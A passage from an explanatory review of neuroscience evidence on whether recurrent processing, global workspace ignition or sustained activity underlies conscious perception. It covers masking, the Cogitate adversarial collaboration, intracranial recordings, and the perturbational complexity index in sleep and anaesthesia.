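The results are good evidence that memantine affects the activity from which a classifier can detect the illusion, but weaker evidence that it strengthens feedback. A classifier also does better when activity varies less from one trial to the next, and Noorman and colleagues suggest that memantine may have reduced this variation. Memantine also acts on receptors for acetylcholine, another neurotransmitter, and may block NMDA receptors on inhibitory neurons, which could increase activity in the cells those neurons normally inhibit. In earlier studies, ketamine, another NMDA blocker, impaired visual processing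 of this general kind.

The results also do not show that people saw the triangle more clearly. In some conditions participants already detected almost every triangle, and with strong masks they detected hardly any, so there was often little room for the drug to improve or worsen detection. The extra information in the EEG may also have had no effect on perception.

Noorman's doctoral thesis, *The role of recurrent processing and NMDA receptor functioning* (2025), concludes that conscious perception depends on recurrent processing, which relies on NMDA receptors, although memantine improved decoding and left detection unchanged. Stronger evidence would come from a drug that weakened recurrent processing and made people miss stimuli they would otherwise have seen.

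In the first experiment, masking lowered the decoding score by 0.123 for the illusion but by only 0.012 for local contrast, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Masks therefore seem to affect the feedforward sweep a little and later processing much more.

### Performance and experience

A person can fail a visual task while still seeing the stimulus. This probably happens in a task that Schönemann, Merkel and colleagues (2026) studied in *Neural limits of temporal feature binding in human visual cortex*. A colour and a tilted pattern appeared in separate places and changed together, for example alternating between red with a left tilt and green with a right tilt. Participants had to say which colour went with which tilt, and failed if the display alternated too fast.

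The researchers recorded brain activity in 45 people using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the magnetic fields this activity produces. In one typical participant, V1 and the neighbouring area V2 responded about 60 ms after each change, higher visual areas at 85 ms, and V1 and V2 again at 115 ms. A statistical analysis suggested that feedback from the higher areas contributed to this second response.

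The time of the second response varied between people, from just under 100 ms to about 150 ms, but for any one person it hardly changed with the speed of the display. Performance fell to chance at almost exactly the speed at which the next change arrived before this response ended. In a control experiment, 11 of the participants ignored the colours and tilts and watched for a change in the central cross, and their second response was only 60% as large.

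The timing of feedback closely matches the limits of people's ability to pair colours with tilts. This is still a correlation, because speeding up the display leaves less time for every other process too. When people fail at this task, they presumably still see the colours and tilts but cannot tell which belong together.

The task also bears on Lamme's argument that recurrence combines the features we see. People can pair colour and tilt at 19–35 cycles per second when both occupy the same place. Schönemann and colleagues take this to mean that the feedforward sweep already carries the combination. If so, the brain needs feedback to combine only some features.

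Some evidence suggests that feedback relies on rhythms of about 20 cycles per second, and feedforward signals on faster ones. In *Investigating the role of beta and gamma tACS in visual processing*, Ilksoy, de la Fuente and colleagues (2026) passed a weak alternating current at 20 cycles per second through the scalps of 31 people while they looked at masked digits. To measure performance and experience separately, the researchers asked participants to judge whether each digit was larger or smaller than 5, then say whether they had seen it.

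The current made people's judgements less accurate but had no detectable effect on their reports of seeing the digits. Ilksoy and colleagues had expected it to affect only whether people saw them. If the current disrupted feedback, this result would suggest that feedback mattered more for the judgement than for the experience. But the researchers could not establish that it did, because rhythms at this frequency were stronger after the stimulation, and recordings from eight electrodes could not show whether communication between areas was impaired.

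*Decoupling of early V5 motion processing from visual awareness* (2018) also separates accuracy from awareness. Signals about motion can reach V5 through V1 or by a faster route that bypasses it. Magnetic pulses over V5 impaired people's accuracy with fast motion as early as 53 ms after the motion appeared. The paper argues that this early processing can occur separately from awareness, which an experiment that measured only accuracy could not have shown.

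### A cue that comes after the mask

A masked word can influence how people respond to related words even when they cannot detect it. This suggests that the feedforward sweep carries the word far enough for the brain to register its meaning. In *Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word*, Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a later cue could make people conscious of such a word after the masks had disrupted recurrent processing in visual areas. Lamme's theory seems to predict that it could not.

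The researchers showed French words for 12 to 48 ms among masks made of symbols. In the first experiment, participants heard a word about 215 ms after the written one disappeared. If the written word was "hedgehog", the spoken word might be "porcupine" or something unrelated, such as "automaton". Participants named the written word, said whether it was in capitals and rated how visible it had been.

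The first three experiments had 51 participants in all. A related cue helped them name the written word, even after the researchers corrected for guesses based on the cue alone. It also made their ratings more accurate in distinguishing trials with a word from trials without one. But the cue did not help them tell capitals from small letters or, in the second experiment, say whether the word had been above or below the centre of the screen. They seemed to have become aware of the word's meaning but not its appearance.

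In the first experiment, when people named the word correctly, they knew whether it was in upper or lower case less often after a related cue (86% of trials) than after an unrelated one (93%). These rates should have been about the same under a simpler explanation, that people had glimpsed a few letters, such as "edg", and used the cue to work out the rest.

Four further experiments, with 72 new participants, used the written word as the cue and compared it with a meaningless sound. A cue before the masks improved both detection and judgements of case, but a cue after them improved only detection. If people were simply combining the cue with a few letters, the cue's timing should not have mattered.

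These results challenge the claim that recurrent processing in visual areas is *necessary* for conscious perception, but they are not conclusive. The researchers did not record brain activity, so they relied on earlier work to argue that the masks had disrupted the loops. When people named the word correctly after a related cue, they still got its case right far more often than the 50% expected by chance, so much of the visual information must have survived. The measure of detection also relied on participants' ratings, and hearing a word that matched an unconscious trace might have made people more confident that a word had appeared without giving them a visual experience of it.

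Rimsky Robert and colleagues consider another reply that Lamme could make. The cue might start recurrent processing in higher areas, such as those in the temporal lobe that help to recognise words, and this local loop could make the meaning conscious even though the loops for the word's appearance had failed. The researchers think this is possible but less straightforward. Feedback is known to help separate a figure from its background, but it is unclear what further local processing a word's meaning would need, since the brain can already represent it unconsciously.

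### Whether local recurrence is enough

To test whether local recurrence is sufficient for experience, researchers look for cases where it occurs without experience. One experiment in Noorman's thesis compared masking with the attentional blink, adjusting the masks so that people detected an illusory triangle about equally well in both conditions. Masking reduced activity at 200–250 ms, which the researchers linked to local recurrence, more than the attentional blink did. Activity at 375–475 ms, which they linked to wider recurrence, was about equally weak in both conditions and closely followed how well people detected the triangle.

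Detection therefore depended on more than the local activity. The experiment cannot show whether experience does too, as a workspace theorist would say, or whether people experienced some of the triangles they failed to report, as Lamme can answer.

Other evidence comes from brain scans showing that visual areas respond to stimuli people do not see. Kozuch replies that the response is usually much weaker. In one experiment, masked words produced 19% of the normal activity in visual areas beyond V1, and 9% in an area further along the visual pathway. He infers that the words never entered recurrent loops. But weaker activity could also mean weaker recurrence rather than none, and fMRI is too slow to distinguish the two.

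Kozuch gives more weight to an objection by Matthias Michel and Adrien Doerig. It concerns an experiment with verniers, pairs of vertical lines, one above the other, with a slight sideways offset. Five people saw two verniers in quick succession, each for 30 ms and with opposite offsets. They perceived a single vernier that was almost straight. A magnetic pulse 45–95 ms after the first vernier appeared made the second one dominate what they saw, while a pulse between 95 and 370 ms made the first dominate.

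The brain therefore seems to keep separate information about the two verniers for more than a third of a second, although people never see them separately. In a similar experiment with moving lines, a vernier shown up to 450 ms after the first could still change what people saw. Recurrent processing has plenty of time to begin in this period, so Michel and Doerig conclude that it can occur without experience.

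Kozuch answers that the information has not yet formed a stable representation. Two shapes that appear in the same place at nearly the same time compete, and each may suppress the other until the visual system settles on an interpretation. He revises the theory to take account of this, and of cases like GY's, in three claims about basic visual features such as colour and motion:

- A person is conscious of a feature if and only if recurrent loops represent it in a stable and "actionable" way.
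- Loops between early and middle-level visual areas are sufficient, presumably when they meet the first condition.
- Such loops typically produce the experience, but others can take their place if something else helps to establish them.

A stable representation survives disturbances such as a magnetic pulse. An actionable representation is one that other parts of the brain could use as a sign that something is present. Kozuch no longer requires V1 to take part in every case. He suggests that in GY, for example, the V5 areas on the two sides of the brain may have formed a loop with each other.

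The stability condition explains the vernier results, but it could also make the theory unfalsifiable, because a defender could dismiss any case of recurrence without experience by saying that the representation must have been unstable. Kozuch suggests looking for independent signs of stability, such as synchronised firing or a pattern of activity settling into an attractor. He accepts that finding these signs during long unconscious processing would count against the theory.

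Actionability also brings Kozuch's theory closer to Dehaene's. Some of the information that workspace theorists call preconscious may be both stable and actionable. Kozuch would count this information as already conscious, whereas Dehaene would count it as conscious only once the workspace had broadcast it. Experiments that rely on reports will struggle to distinguish these views, because reporting a stimulus requires the broadcast.

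Kozuch's claim about V1 is easier to test. He proposes repeating Pascual-Leone and Walsh's experiment with a third pulse, over V5 on the other side of the brain. If the two V5 areas can form a loop without V1, the phosphene should return.

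## Recordings of how long and how widely activity lasts

Masks, magnetic pulses and drugs can show whether perception depends on feedback, but not how long neural activity normally lasts or how far it spreads. To measure these, researchers record brain activity in people who see a stimulus clearly, or who see the same faint stimulus on some trials and miss it on others. If self-sustaining activity is a neural correlate of consciousness, it should last as long as the experience does and should not depend on continued input.

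### Why lasting activity may not be self-sustaining

A neuron that fires for as long as a picture is on a screen may only be passing on a steady signal from the eyes. In the equation for a population that excites itself, a constant input I holds the firing rate at I/(1 − w) for any feedback strength w below 1. Suppose the time constant is 10 ms and the picture stays on for one second. Without feedback, the population fires at rate I the whole time, and its activity falls below 1% of that rate within 50 ms after the picture disappears. With w = 0.5, it fires at 2I and takes 100 ms to fall by the same proportion.

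In both cases the activity lasts about as long as the picture. The loop doubles the firing rate, but an experimenter who records 2I does not know what the rate would have been without the loop. To show that activity sustains itself, the experimenter has to remove the input and find that the activity continues.

### A test agreed by both sides

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Researchers committed to neither theory collected and analysed the data. The whole group calls itself the Cogitate Consortium.

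Of the 256 participants, 120 had fMRI scans and 102 had MEG recordings. The other 34 were epilepsy patients whose doctors had placed electrodes inside their skulls to locate the source of their seizures. fMRI is good at showing where activity occurs and MEG at showing when. The electrodes show both, but only in the areas where doctors placed them.

Participants saw faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In some blocks they pressed a button whenever a particular face or object appeared, so the letters and shapes were irrelevant to the task, though still clearly visible. In other blocks the faces and objects were irrelevant. The main tests of duration used the irrelevant pictures to minimize task-related activity.

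| | Integrated information theory predicted | Workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the picture? | Mainly in posterior cortex, with nothing added by prefrontal cortex | In prefrontal cortex too | Category in both, but orientation clearly only in posterior cortex |
| How long does activity last? | As long as the picture, in posterior cortex | A short burst in prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it disappears | Some lasting activity in posterior cortex; a prefrontal burst only at the start |
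| Which areas synchronise? | Higher visual areas with V1 and V2, throughout | Higher visual areas with prefrontal cortex, briefly | Neither pattern on the agreed measure |

Posterior cortex here means parts of the occipital, temporal and parietal lobes. Of the 657 electrodes there, 194 responded to the pictures, but only 25 stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Twelve of these, mostly in early visual areas, did so for every kind of picture. Of the 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 stayed active this long, and most of the others responded briefly when the face appeared.

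A classifier using all the posterior electrodes together could distinguish faces from objects with over 95% accuracy for roughly as long as the picture lasted. But information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, while the face was still visible. Ferrante and colleagues count this fading as a problem for integrated information theory.

In prefrontal cortex, a classifier distinguished faces from objects with about 70% accuracy, but the pattern it relied on lasted only 0.2–0.4 seconds, however long the picture stayed on. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found such pairs at 10 electrodes in visual cortex, so it could detect them. A looser, exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both the start and the end of the picture, though earlier than predicted.

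Neither result demonstrates self-sustaining activity. Activity at the 25 posterior electrodes tracked the picture's duration because it fell when the picture disappeared. The prefrontal burst ended while the picture was still there, so it did not have to outlast its input. Ignition could produce such a burst, but neurons that respond to a change and then adapt could also produce one without any loop.

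Synchrony between higher visual areas and V1 and V2 lasted less than 0.75 seconds and occurred at 2–25 cycles per second, not at the faster gamma rhythms that integrated information theory had predicted. Most of it arose because the areas responded to the same picture at the same time. An exploratory measure that removed these shared responses and compared the strength of activity showed brief links between higher visual areas and prefrontal cortex. This result is closer to what workspace theory predicted, but it did not come from the measure the two sides had agreed on.

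### How each side replied

Supporters of integrated information theory replied that the experiment confirmed their main claim, that posterior cortex is enough for conscious perception. They attributed the missing synchrony partly to poor coverage, since only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2, compared with 472 in prefrontal cortex. They also complained that the synchrony analysis included electrodes with only brief responses, contrary to the original plan. Small eye movements, which became more common after half a second, might have shifted the picture onto different V1 neurons.

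Finally, they suggested that lasting synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The first three points are reasonable explanations for a negative result, but the last changes the prediction after the fact. Recordings from animals may provide better coverage. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test the same theories in monkeys and mice.

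The data also do not establish the claim that posterior cortex is enough. The prefrontal burst occurred too, and the experiment did not remove it to see whether people still saw the pictures.

In a lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene (2026) replied for the workspace side. He argued that a second ignition was never a core prediction, because it depends on what people are attending to. He suggests that participants may have noticed each picture, then turned their thoughts elsewhere and failed to register its disappearance. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) had made the prediction conditional on people consciously detecting the end of the stimulus. But the experiment did not check whether they did, and Ferrante and colleagues regard the change to a blank screen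 as an obvious change in what participants experienced.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a paper about measurement across theories of consciousness, argues that insensitive measurement cannot explain the missing ignition, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when the picture appeared. This is correct, but it does not answer Dehaene's point, which is about attention.

Dehaene also objects to treating the lasting visual activity as evidence for integrated information theory. He argues that any physiologist would have expected it, because visual neurons respond selectively to pictures even under general anaesthesia. He adds that the experiment cannot separate conscious from unconscious processing, since participants saw every picture. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the prefrontal burst, which Dehaene counts as ignition.

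A follow-up that Dehaene co-authored, *Discrete episodes of conscious access revealed by the psychological refractory period*, tested his suggestion that people were conscious of the pictures only briefly. When two tasks come close together, people respond more slowly to the second, an effect called the psychological refractory period. Workspace theorists attribute the delay to the workspace handling only one thing at a time. Participants responded to sounds that came near the start or end of a picture. The start of a picture slowed their responses even when the picture required no response. The end had a much weaker and less consistent effect.

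This supports Dehaene's account of how long a picture occupies the workspace, but it does not show how long the person sees the picture. Lamme would expect the person to keep seeing it, through activity in visual areas, after it has left the workspace.

Workspace theorists also seem to have two different accounts of what happens between the bursts. Before the experiment, they said that an experience can continue while the workspace stores its content without firing, which would mean that ignition updates the experience but does not keep it going. In his lecture, Dehaene suggests instead that the experience may be about as short as the burst. Someone looking at a portrait for a second and a half might then be conscious of it for only a fraction of that time.

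### What electrodes inside the skull have found

The Cogitate recordings agree with earlier ones. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of 37 studies of people with electrodes in their brains, describes an experiment by Gerber and colleagues in which ten patients saw faces and houses for varying times. Many sites in early visual cortex tracked how long the picture lasted, but very few in the inferior temporal cortex did. Only two sites tracked duration and also distinguished faces from houses, and both were in an area that specialises in faces. A later analysis of these data could identify what patients were seeing from activity in occipital and temporal cortex for the whole presentation, but from activity in parietal and frontal cortex only briefly.

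These experiments used clearly visible pictures. Others compare seen with unseen stimuli, and two from 2009 are often cited as recordings of ignition:

- Gaillard and colleagues showed words to ten patients. Visual areas responded early whether or not a mask hid the word. From about 200 ms, activity at the same sites was stronger for visible words. Visible words also produced lasting prefrontal activity and more synchrony between distant areas.
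- Fisch and colleagues asked eleven patients to recognise masked pictures. From about 150 ms, activity in higher visual areas increased disproportionately when the patient recognised the picture.

Patients in both experiments had to report what they saw, so the frontal activity may reflect preparing the report. Across all the studies, activity typically begins to differ between seen and unseen stimuli at about 250 ms in higher visual and prefrontal areas. But the onset ranges from under 100 to over 300 ms in visual areas, and from 200 to over 500 ms in prefrontal and parietal areas. This variation is too large for exact onset times to distinguish between the theories.

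Stockart and colleagues tried to remove the effect of reporting in an experiment with 29 patients. They trained a classifier to distinguish seen from unseen faces, using brain activity from trials in which patients pressed a button immediately. When patients had to wait before answering, the classifier still worked in every region examined. When patients made no report at all, the researchers tested it on stronger and fainter faces instead, assuming that people saw the stronger ones more often. It could distinguish the two from activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, but not from parietal or frontal activity.

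This favours Lamme over Dehaene, but only weakly, because each electrode averages over many neurons and could miss a small group of prefrontal neurons that represented the face. Dehaene cites recordings from single neurons in monkeys that suggest such groups exist. When each eye saw a different direction of motion, the monkeys' involuntary eye movements indicated which direction they were perceiving. Prefrontal neurons switched on and off as the perceived direction changed, although the monkeys did not have to report anything.

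In another experiment he describes, monkeys were shown a new picture every 100 ms. Prefrontal neurons still distinguished the pictures, but the late, amplified part of the response was much shorter than usual. If the monkeys saw every picture, experience does not require several hundred milliseconds of prefrontal activity.

Dehaene describes 15 patients with damage to the left prefrontal cortex who had more difficulty than healthy people in seeing masked digits. Even when they named the digits as well as healthy people did, they reported seeing fewer of them. Prefrontal cortex therefore seems to affect what people see, or at least what they say they see. But the patients could still see digits when the mask came late enough, so the damaged tissue was not essential for seeing them.

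### All-or-none responses with and without a report

A bistable circuit should respond to a faint stimulus either strongly or hardly at all. Average activity is a poor test of this, because a response that increases steeply but smoothly can produce the same average. Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) instead examined how much the response varied from trial to trial in *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*.

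To see why this helps, suppose that a sound produces a strong response on a proportion p of trials and a weak one on the rest, and that the average difference between them is d. If each kind of response also varies randomly with standard deviation σ, the variance across all trials is

σ² + p(1 − p)d²

The second term is largest when p is one half, near the threshold of hearing. With σ = 2 and d = 10, the standard deviation is 2 for sounds that always or never produce the strong response, but about 5.4 for sounds that produce it half the time. If the response grew smoothly and its random variation stayed the same, the standard deviation would be 2 at every sound level.

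Twenty people listened to vowels in continuous noise while researchers recorded their EEG. In one session, the listeners identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. Until about 250 ms after the vowel began, EEG variability either stayed flat or rose steadily with the vowel's strength. After that, it peaked near the threshold for hearing the vowel, as did the variability of the ratings. The later patterns of activity each lasted about 200 ms.

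In another session, the same people heard the sounds but had no task involving them. Their late responses still divided into strong and weak. When the researchers interrupted them at random moments to ask what they were conscious of, the late activity predicted their answers. This activity seemed to come from the same networks as before, except for some frontal areas involved in carrying out tasks.

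This is good evidence that the all-or-none response does not depend on reporting, but weaker evidence for a loop. A chain of neurons with no feedback could also respond strongly on trials when people attended to the sounds and weakly on trials when they were thinking about something else.

Cohen et al. (2024) obtained a partly different result with masked faces. Participants either reported whether they saw a face or watched for an occasional green circle. The N2, a brief signal at about 250–300 ms, tracked awareness of the face in both conditions, but the later P300 wave appeared only when participants reported on the face. The researchers also trained a classifier on activity at one moment and tested it at others, which works only if a pattern of activity lasts. They found a lasting pattern only in the report condition.

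Dehaene and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in the same way and did find lasting patterns that began after 200 ms whenever people were aware of the stimulus. The experiments therefore consistently show that an early response can occur without a report, but their results conflict on whether prolonged activity can.

A second Cogitate experiment may help. Faces and objects appear while participants play a demanding video game, and on occasional trials the experimenters ask half a second later whether participants saw one. In the early results that Dehaene presents, signals at about 200 and 350 ms differed between seen and unseen pictures, but the P300 came only after the question.

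### The thalamus and frontal cortex

Recordings from the cortex alone may miss part of the loop. In a 2025 *Science* paper, Fang and colleagues reported recordings from five patients with electrodes in both the thalamus and prefrontal cortex. The patients looked at faint striped patterns and had to wait before they could prepare a response.

From about 200 ms, activity in the thalamus differed between seen and unseen patterns. According to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, the difference appeared earlier and was larger in the intralaminar and medial nuclei, two groups of neurons deep in the thalamus, than in the ventral nuclei. Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified* reports that thalamic and prefrontal activity became synchronised as perception began. A statistical analysis suggested that the thalamus was driving prefrontal cortex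 rather than the reverse.

In a letter, *Neural mechanism of conscious perception for potential clinical applications* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), members of the same team call these nuclei the true "gatekeepers" of conscious perception. The *Science* paper has "thalamofrontal loop" in its title, but influence in mainly one direction fits a gate better than a reverberating circuit. A gate could let a signal into prefrontal cortex without any activity circulating afterwards. The patients also knew they would have to report what they had seen, so some of the activity may reflect the decision.

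The state of the thalamus before a stimulus arrives may affect whether a person perceives it. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* describes six patients whose success at detecting a visual stimulus depended on the phase of slow thalamic and prefrontal rhythms before it appeared. Dehaene and Changeux's simulated workspace behaved similarly. At least part of the thalamus's contribution is therefore a precondition of the experience. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025) describes a more direct approach, using focused ultrasound to alter activity in different parts of the thalamus while people look at faint stimuli.

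The thalamus could also help cortical activity last without carrying any content itself. *Thalamic amplification of cortical connectivity sustains attentional control* (Schmitt, Wimmer and colleagues, 2017) found that in mice the thalamus strengthens the effective connections between cortical neurons. This would raise w in the equation. If w were already close to 1, even a small increase could make cortical activity last much longer.

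### Lasting traces of stimuli nobody reports seeing

Several of the studies in *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* suggest that unseen stimuli can leave more than brief traces, which would count against the idea that lasting activity is sufficient for experience. In three patients, the emotional meaning of masked words affected the amygdala, an area involved in emotion, about 870 ms after the word appeared. This could have been a delayed response, so it does not show that neurons kept firing throughout.

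Single-neuron recordings are more informative. Reber and colleagues studied 21 patients during the attentional blink. Many neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, responded to pictures that the patients said they had not seen. These responses were generally weaker and later than those to pictures they reported seeing, and less well preserved towards the front of the lobe. Some still lasted several hundred milliseconds, as long as many of the responses that researchers interpret as ignition.

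Activity can also begin well before the experience it matches. When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one for a while and then the other. In two of the studies, neurons in the temporal and lateral occipital cortex began to favour the new picture more than a second before people reported the switch. Reaction time must account for some of that interval, but probably not all of it.

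Menétrey, Herzog and Pascucci (2026), in *Sequential neural dynamics*, recorded EEG while people watched a sequence of moving lines in which several verniers are seen as one. The brain first registered the individual stimuli unconsciously. A different pattern of activity, at about 400–600 ms, matched what people said they saw. This adds to the evidence that Michel and Doerig used against Lamme, because the earlier activity lasted for hundreds of milliseconds without a matching experience.

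Dehaene can reply that all these traces were too local or too weak to count as ignition. But then the spread and strength of activity, rather than its duration, have to distinguish conscious from unconscious processing. Lamme can reply that people experienced the stimuli but could not report them. This is harder to believe for the verniers, because people report a single combined vernier instead.

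### Memory without continuous firing

Conversely, the brain may be able to hold a content in memory with little continuing activity. In "activity-silent" working memory, recent firing temporarily changes the connections between neurons. This change outlasts the firing, and later input can turn it back into activity.

The equation for a self-exciting population shows how this could work. Suppose two populations, A and B, each have a feedback strength w of 0.8, and recent firing has temporarily raised A's to 0.9. Both are silent, so a recording would show no difference between them. If both then receive the same weak input I, their steady rates are I/(1 − w), so A rises to 10I and B only to 5I. Because the input is identical, the difference in response shows which population was active earlier. In both populations w is below 1, so neither has self-sustaining activity, even though both have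 wiring loops.

Workspace theorists use this kind of storage to explain the gap between ignitions. As Melloni and colleagues put it before the Cogitate experiment, people consciously retrieve something from working memory only during short bursts of activity, such as towards the end of a delay. A person could then remember a telephone number for ten seconds while being conscious of it for only part of that time.

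Silent storage also matters for telling the experience of a stimulus from the memory of it. If the brain can store the memory silently, firing that continues after a seen stimulus is not necessarily the memory, which makes it a somewhat better candidate for a correlate of the experience. But prefrontal neurons keep firing in some memory tasks, as Fuster and Alexander found, and people in a perception experiment may store what they saw either way. To separate experience from memory, an experimenter could distract people just after the stimulus, so that they stopped thinking about it but could still recall it later. If the firing stopped with the distraction, it could not be what preserved the memory, although it might still have kept the stimulus in mind until then.

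## Sleep, anaesthesia, seizures and isolated brain tissue

Almost everyone in the experiments so far was awake. If loops matter for consciousness, they should also break down when a person loses consciousness altogether, and recover when the person wakes or dreams. Researchers can test this using sleep and anaesthesia, although these bear more on the level of consciousness than on its contents. They can use seizures, the spinal cord and surgically isolated cortex to test whether loops can keep running without consciousness.

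### Following a magnetic pulse through the brain

A sleeping person does not respond to pictures, so researchers stimulate the brain directly with a magnetic pulse and record the resulting activity with EEG. In *Breakdown of cortical effective connectivity during sleep* (2005), Marcello Massimini and colleagues stimulated the premotor cortex, an area that helps to plan movements. When people were awake, the stimulated area responded after about 15 ms, and waves of activity then travelled to connected areas several centimetres away. During non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements), the first response was stronger but died out quickly and did not spread.

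A stronger pulse does spread during non-REM sleep. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) found in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* that such a pulse sets off a slow wave in which many regions stay active together for a few hundred milliseconds. Anyone who measured only how long the activity lasted and how widely it spread could mistake this wave for ignition.

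To tell the two apart, Casali and colleagues devised the perturbational complexity index (PCI), which measures how varied the response is:

1. They apply the pulse to one spot well over a hundred times and average the EEG from the first 300 ms after each pulse.
2. From the scalp signals, they estimate the activity at thousands of points on the cortex, and use a statistical test to find when each point responded.
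3. They fill in a table with a row for each point and a column for each moment, writing 1 where there was a response and 0 where there was none.
4. A compression algorithm counts c, the number of different patterns needed to rebuild the table.
5. They divide c by the number of patterns expected in a random table with the same size and the same proportion of 1s.

For a table with L entries, this gives

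PCI = c log₂L / (L × H)

where H is the entropy of the table. If p is the proportion of 1s, H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). Suppose that a table has a million entries and a tenth of them are 1s. H is then about 0.47, and a random table would need about 23,500 patterns. A response that needed half as many would have a PCI of 0.5.

A local response scores low because most rows contain only 0s. A uniform wave also scores low, because the rows largely repeat one another. A high score requires the pulse to affect many areas in different ways. Random brain activity would score high too, but averaging over many pulses keeps most of it out of the table.

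PCI does not measure feedback separately, so a signal that passed along a branching chain of areas and never returned could also produce a varied table. Casali and colleagues found that the responses of conscious and unconscious people start to diverge about 100 ms after the pulse. They note that this is about how long feedforward and feedback connections need to start exchanging signals, but a slow one-way chain would also fit the timing.

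### How well the index works

| State | People | Range of PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Light sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Midazolam, deep sedation | 6 | 0.23–0.31 |
| Propofol anaesthesia | 6 | 0.13–0.30 |
| Xenon anaesthesia | 6 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |

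People in a vegetative state are awake at times but show no sign of awareness. People in a minimally conscious state show some signs, such as following an object with their eyes. The two people with locked-in syndrome were fully aware but could communicate only by moving their eyes up and down. Their high scores suggest that PCI does not depend on the ability to move. Casali and colleagues also tested one person during REM sleep, who scored 0.46 and reported a dream on waking.

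Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) ran a larger test in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, with 150 people who could say, at the time or afterwards, whether they had been conscious. A cut-off of 0.31 on the index separated conscious from unconscious states without error, even for people who had been dreaming or under ketamine, and so were conscious but disconnected from their surroundings. The result was perfect partly because the researchers chose the cut-off to fit these same people.

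They then applied the index to patients who could not communicate. It was above the cut-off in 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7%) and 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state. These nine could not report whether they were conscious, so they may have been conscious without being able to show it, or the index may have been wrong about them.

*Covert brain complexity in the intensive care unit* (Fecchio, Schreier and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case soon after a brain injury. Bedside examination, brain scans and ordinary EEG all suggested a vegetative state, but the brain's response to magnetic pulses showed signs of consciousness. A single case cannot establish how often this happens. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Using Brain Measurements to Detect and Predict Recovery of Consciousness in Adults*, a trial planned for 120 intensive-care patients, will compare such results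 with the patients' condition six months later.

A low score on the perturbation complexity index (PCI) does not always mean less consciousness. *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index* (Hagan, Buss and colleagues, 2026) used a newer version of the index. Scores were significantly lower in people with the disease, according to Neuroscience News' *Brain Stimulation Method Can Evaluate Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease*. People with early Alzheimer's are plainly conscious, though their attention and memory are impaired. Damage to the connections between brain areas could lower PCI in someone whose experience is otherwise much the same.

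### Silent periods

In deep sleep, cortical neurons alternate between firing and silence roughly once a second, and EEG picks up the alternation as slow waves. The silent periods, which researchers call OFF-periods, can explain why the response to a pulse breaks down:

1. The pulse makes the neurons under the coil fire strongly.
2. During deep sleep, the brainstem releases less of the chemicals that keep cortical neurons ready to fire, so a burst of firing tips them into silence.
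3. Any signals that return from other areas during the silence have little effect, and the exchange stops.
4. When the neurons start firing again, their activity no longer depends on the pulse.

Fatigue also ends ignition in Dehaene and Changeux's simulated workspace, but only after the areas have exchanged signals for 200–300 ms. In deep sleep, neurons fall silent before much of an exchange can develop.

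Silent periods can occur in people who are awake. The review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* describes stroke patients in whom a pulse near the damaged tissue produced a slow wave like those of sleep. In some patients, the slow waves appeared in EEG only after a pulse. The patients stayed conscious, presumably because the rest of the cortex worked normally. As the slow waves faded, the complexity of the local response recovered. One study linked this recovery to overall clinical improvement, while another found no link with the recovery of movement.

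### Feedback under anaesthesia

Anaesthetics act on many parts of the brain, so a change under anaesthesia may be unrelated to the loss of consciousness. The case for feedback is stronger if drugs that work in different ways all disrupt it.

Suzuki and Larkum (2020) looked for such an effect inside single cells. Layer 5 pyramidal neurons have their cell bodies deep in the cortex, where many feedforward signals arrive. A long branch, the apical dendrite, runs from the cell body up to the surface, where much of the feedback from higher areas arrives. This feedback can influence the cell's output only if the excitation it causes there reaches the cell body.

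Suzuki and Larkum used light to excite the tops of these branches in mice. The cell bodies fired strongly when the mice were awake, but not under anaesthesia. *Sevoflurane Inhibits Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons via Kv1.2‐Dependent Modulation of Subthreshold Currents* lists ketamine, isoflurane and urethane as the drugs known to have this effect, and adds that switching off POm, a nucleus of the thalamus, also uncouples the two ends of the cell. A brain in this condition would keep all its feedback connections and still send signals along them, but the signals would no longer affect what the receiving cells did.

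This uncoupling could explain how anaesthetics stop recurrent processing while leaving the feedforward sweep largely intact, but ketamine poses a problem. Casarotto and colleagues counted people under ketamine as conscious because they later reported vivid experiences, and found that their PCI was high. If ketamine uncouples the cells in people as it does in mice, uncoupling cannot be enough to abolish experience. The mice may have been more deeply anaesthetised than those people, or the uncoupling may mainly cut a person off from the outside world. Recording from the same cells at doses that do and do not allow dreaming would help to decide between these possibilities.

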